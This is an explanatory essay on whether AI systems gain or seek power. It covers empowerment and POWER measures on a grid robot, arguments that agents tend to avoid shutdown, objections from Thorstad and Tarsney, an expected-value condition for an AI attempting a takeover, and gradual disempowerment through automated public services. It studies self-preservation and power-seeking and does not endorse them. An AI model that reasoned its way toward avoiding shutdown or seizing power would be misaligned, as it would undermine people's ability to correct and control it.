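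A related measure, empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, doesn't use rewards at all. It measures how much an agent's choice of actions can determine about what happens next. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply

$$\log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of distinct futures that the agent can select.

A robot on a five-by-five grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. From the centre it can reach five squares in one move, counting its own, but from a corner only three. The table also gives the robot's POWER when only the reward of its next square counts and each square's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ such rewards is $N/(N+1)$ on average.

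| Position | Possible next squares | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| Edge, but not a corner | 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.80 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Shut down | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The centre loses its advantage if the robot can plan far enough ahead. In eight moves the robot can get from any square to any other, so empowerment is $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits, everywhere on the grid. POWER likewise approaches 0.96 everywhere for a very patient robot. In shutdown, empowerment stays at 0 bits and POWER at 0.50, however patient the robot is.

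Both measures describe the options a situation offers, regardless of the robot's goals. A robot with no goals has 2.32 bits of empowerment in the centre, the same as a robot with ambitious goals. Banzhaf's count of pivotal votes is likewise independent of the voters' goals.

However, POWER and empowerment measure an agent's power to do things, while the gradual argument is mainly about power over people. Neither measure accounts for how much anyone else depends on the agent. A robot alone on an empty grid has no power over anybody. The county's benefits system can only approve or reject a claim, so its empowerment over that claim is 1 bit, which is less than the robot has even in a corner. Yet the system's decision may determine whether a tenant keeps a home.

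### Does useful mean likely?

Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to situations, having more options gives an agent at least as much POWER. They also proved that keeping options open tends to be the best policy, which gives many agents a reason to avoid shutdown. If a very patient robot has to choose between shutdown and the grid, and all 26 situations have random rewards, shutdown is the best situation about 4% of the time.

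Thorstad doubts that such counts can predict behaviour. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of 100 connected situations in which the robot harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same reasoning, the best situation is in Dreamland 100 times out of 125, so 80% of robots should go there. If a sensible robot would instead treat all the sheep-counting as one situation, then both this result and the conclusion about shutdown depend on how the modeller divides up the world.

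This is a good objection to using a count of situations to infer what agents will do. It also applies to empowerment, which would give Dreamland 6.64 bits. Before using either measure on a real system, someone has to decide which differences between futures matter, and that decision can't be entirely neutral about goals.

Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A trained system's values are also not a random draw from all possible values. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old woman crossing the road, even if there are a hundred ways to harm her and only one way to help her.

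Thorstad's evidence that AI systems have suitable scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and the model's answer was no. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not how a more capable system would act if it had the opportunity.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about instrumental convergence. In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. Such an agent would almost certainly take an option that widened its range in every direction, as extra money or energy might.

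Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options:

- The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

The first option guarantees a good result for an agent that is content with every outcome but one, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better with the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can correctly predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

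The prediction of instrumental convergence is more useful for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is valuable for almost any goal. It may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do when many actors hold each other in check and seizing power is dangerous. The usefulness of the prediction therefore depends partly on how much power people have already given to AI systems, which is the subject of the gradual argument.

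### Is it power if nothing wills it?

Weber's definition of power requires a will, so a system without one has no power. The benefits system can have power by Dahl's measure, because its decisions change what tenants do. Dowding's test of how an actor responds to a challenge counts against the system having power, because without motives it would do nothing to stop the county from replacing it.

But power can also be defined so broadly that everything has it. A landslide that blocks a road affects what drivers do, but nobody would call it a powerful actor. The benefits system differs from a landslide because it treats one tenant differently from another and tenants adapt to its decisions. They may gather documents that help their claims or move out of a flat that it won't pay for. In these respects the system fills the caseworker's role, even if it has none of the caseworker's intentions.

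It therefore makes sense to say that the position carries power and that the system has influence through it. This power also doesn't depend on the system's goals. If the county replaced the system with one that had different aims, those aims would affect who got the money, but tenants would still need the new system's approval.

### Who would hold it?

At first, the county holds most of the power because it writes the system's instructions. A generous council could tell the system to give tenants the benefit of the doubt, and the next council could tell it to do the opposite. Caseworkers might have objected to a cruel instruction or quietly ignored it, so a system that always obeys gives its owner more control than a staff of twenty would.

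Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that a handful of people with a data centre could eventually do work that now takes a whole organisation, and calls the resulting concentration of power unprecedented (The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). AI systems could take over most jobs while remaining entirely under human control, but very few people would hold that control, and others would lose influence to them.

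An intruder who changed the system's instructions would gain the owner's power without winning an election or persuading any caseworkers. That power is vulnerable to capture, much as SWIFT's position was, except that an intruder may act in secret.

It's also possible that nobody would hold the power in any useful sense. By the tenth year, the county may not understand why the system rejects certain claims, and the supplier may know only that it passes the agreed tests. The county can still shut the system down, but can't correct it. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in law if AI systems draft and interpret rules too complex for people to understand. Politicians would formally be in charge but would rely on AI to tell them what the law was.

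Finally, the system itself could hold the power if it later acquired motives of its own, perhaps through an update or further training. It would already occupy the position, so it would not have to seek it.

### If motives come later

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about power-seeking AI, points out that seeking power is rational only if there is a realistic chance of success, and not merely because power would be useful. Suppose an agent values success at $S$, failure at $F$, and carrying on as before at $A$. Trying to seize power gives it a better expected result only if its probability of success $p$ satisfies

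$$p > \frac{A-F}{S-F}$$

If an agent values seizing power at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and carrying on as before at 60, an attempt is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 60%. A system that runs one benefits office might have almost no chance, so it would do better to carry on assessing claims. If people later put the same system in charge of payments, police and power stations, its chance might rise to 70%, and trying to seize power would become the better choice even though its goals had not changed.

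The gradual argument and the power-seeking argument can therefore reinforce each other. People who extend a system's role for ordinary reasons may also be raising $p$. Whether this leads to a takeover still depends on the system's goals, which determine the other three numbers. If carrying on is worth 95 to it, a 70% chance of success is not enough. Tarsney also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when doing so would serve its other goals. Such an agent might not attempt a takeover however likely it was to succeed.

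People can reduce the danger by trying to train systems that don't want power, or by not putting any system in a position from which a bid for power would probably succeed. The second approach doesn't require them to know what the system wants, which helps because a system with bad aims would have reason to hide them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual accounts leave out the social mechanisms through which people respond to new technology, and that they include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. English textile workers, for example, attacked machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička expects more such responses as skilled workers lose their jobs, with different outcomes in Europe, China and the United States because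 their institutions differ.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose AI systems make 5% of a society's important decisions, and this share grows by 20% a year. It will reach 100% in under 17 years. Now suppose that resistance lowers the growth rate by half a percentage point for every percentage point of the share. The growth rate then falls to zero as the share approaches 40%. The two cases start out almost identically, so early growth alone can't show which of them a society is in.

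Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about resistance, though they do offer some mechanism, explaining in some detail why competition pushes companies and states to adopt AI. They also have a good reply about strikes. Screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts, but a strike would not hurt studios that no longer needed writers. Such resistance works best while employers still depend on the people who resist. Jedlička also accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

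Companies can hold back, too. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing (The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*). They also called for an international body that could slow development when necessary, which suggests they don't expect individual restraint to be enough, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

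Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, doubts that people would gradually lose control if their AI systems served them faithfully. Loyal assistants could help tenants learn that the county was losing its last caseworkers and campaign to keep them. This objection is serious because the same technology could strengthen both sides.

The reply is that every system can do what its user asks while the overall result is something nobody wanted. The county's system serves the county and the tenants' assistants serve the tenants, but neither makes caseworkers cheaper. The strength of this reply depends on competition. A county has no rival that will put it out of business, so its voters can decide to pay for caseworkers. A company whose rivals have cut their costs has much less choice. The gradual argument is therefore more convincing about markets, and about states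 that fear military defeat, than about local services.

### Whether losing relative power is bad

People might lose most of their influence relative to AI systems without being worse off. In the earlier example, households controlled a much smaller share of the economy but could buy more than before. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that a culture in which AI systems produce most of the stories and news, still for a human audience, is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

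One actor can also gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each so accommodating that they would accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each has complete power over the order, and none has less because the others have it too. An AI system that could do a great deal but always deferred to people would not reduce their power.

Kulveit and colleagues worry most that people would be less able to correct things that went wrong. Households that buy 80 out of 400 are comfortable as long as whoever controls the other 320 leaves them enough land and energy. If they were left with too little, threatening to stop working would not help, because nobody would need their work. They would have to rely on laws, ownership or the goodwill of those in control.

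People sometimes live well without anyone needing their labour, as pensioners do in rich countries. But pensioners can vote, many own property, and the workers who support them expect to be pensioners one day. Voting and property rights could still protect people in an economy run by AI if the state continued to enforce them, but the protection that comes from workers' expectations would be lost, since an AI system has no reason to expect that it will ever be in a pensioner's place.
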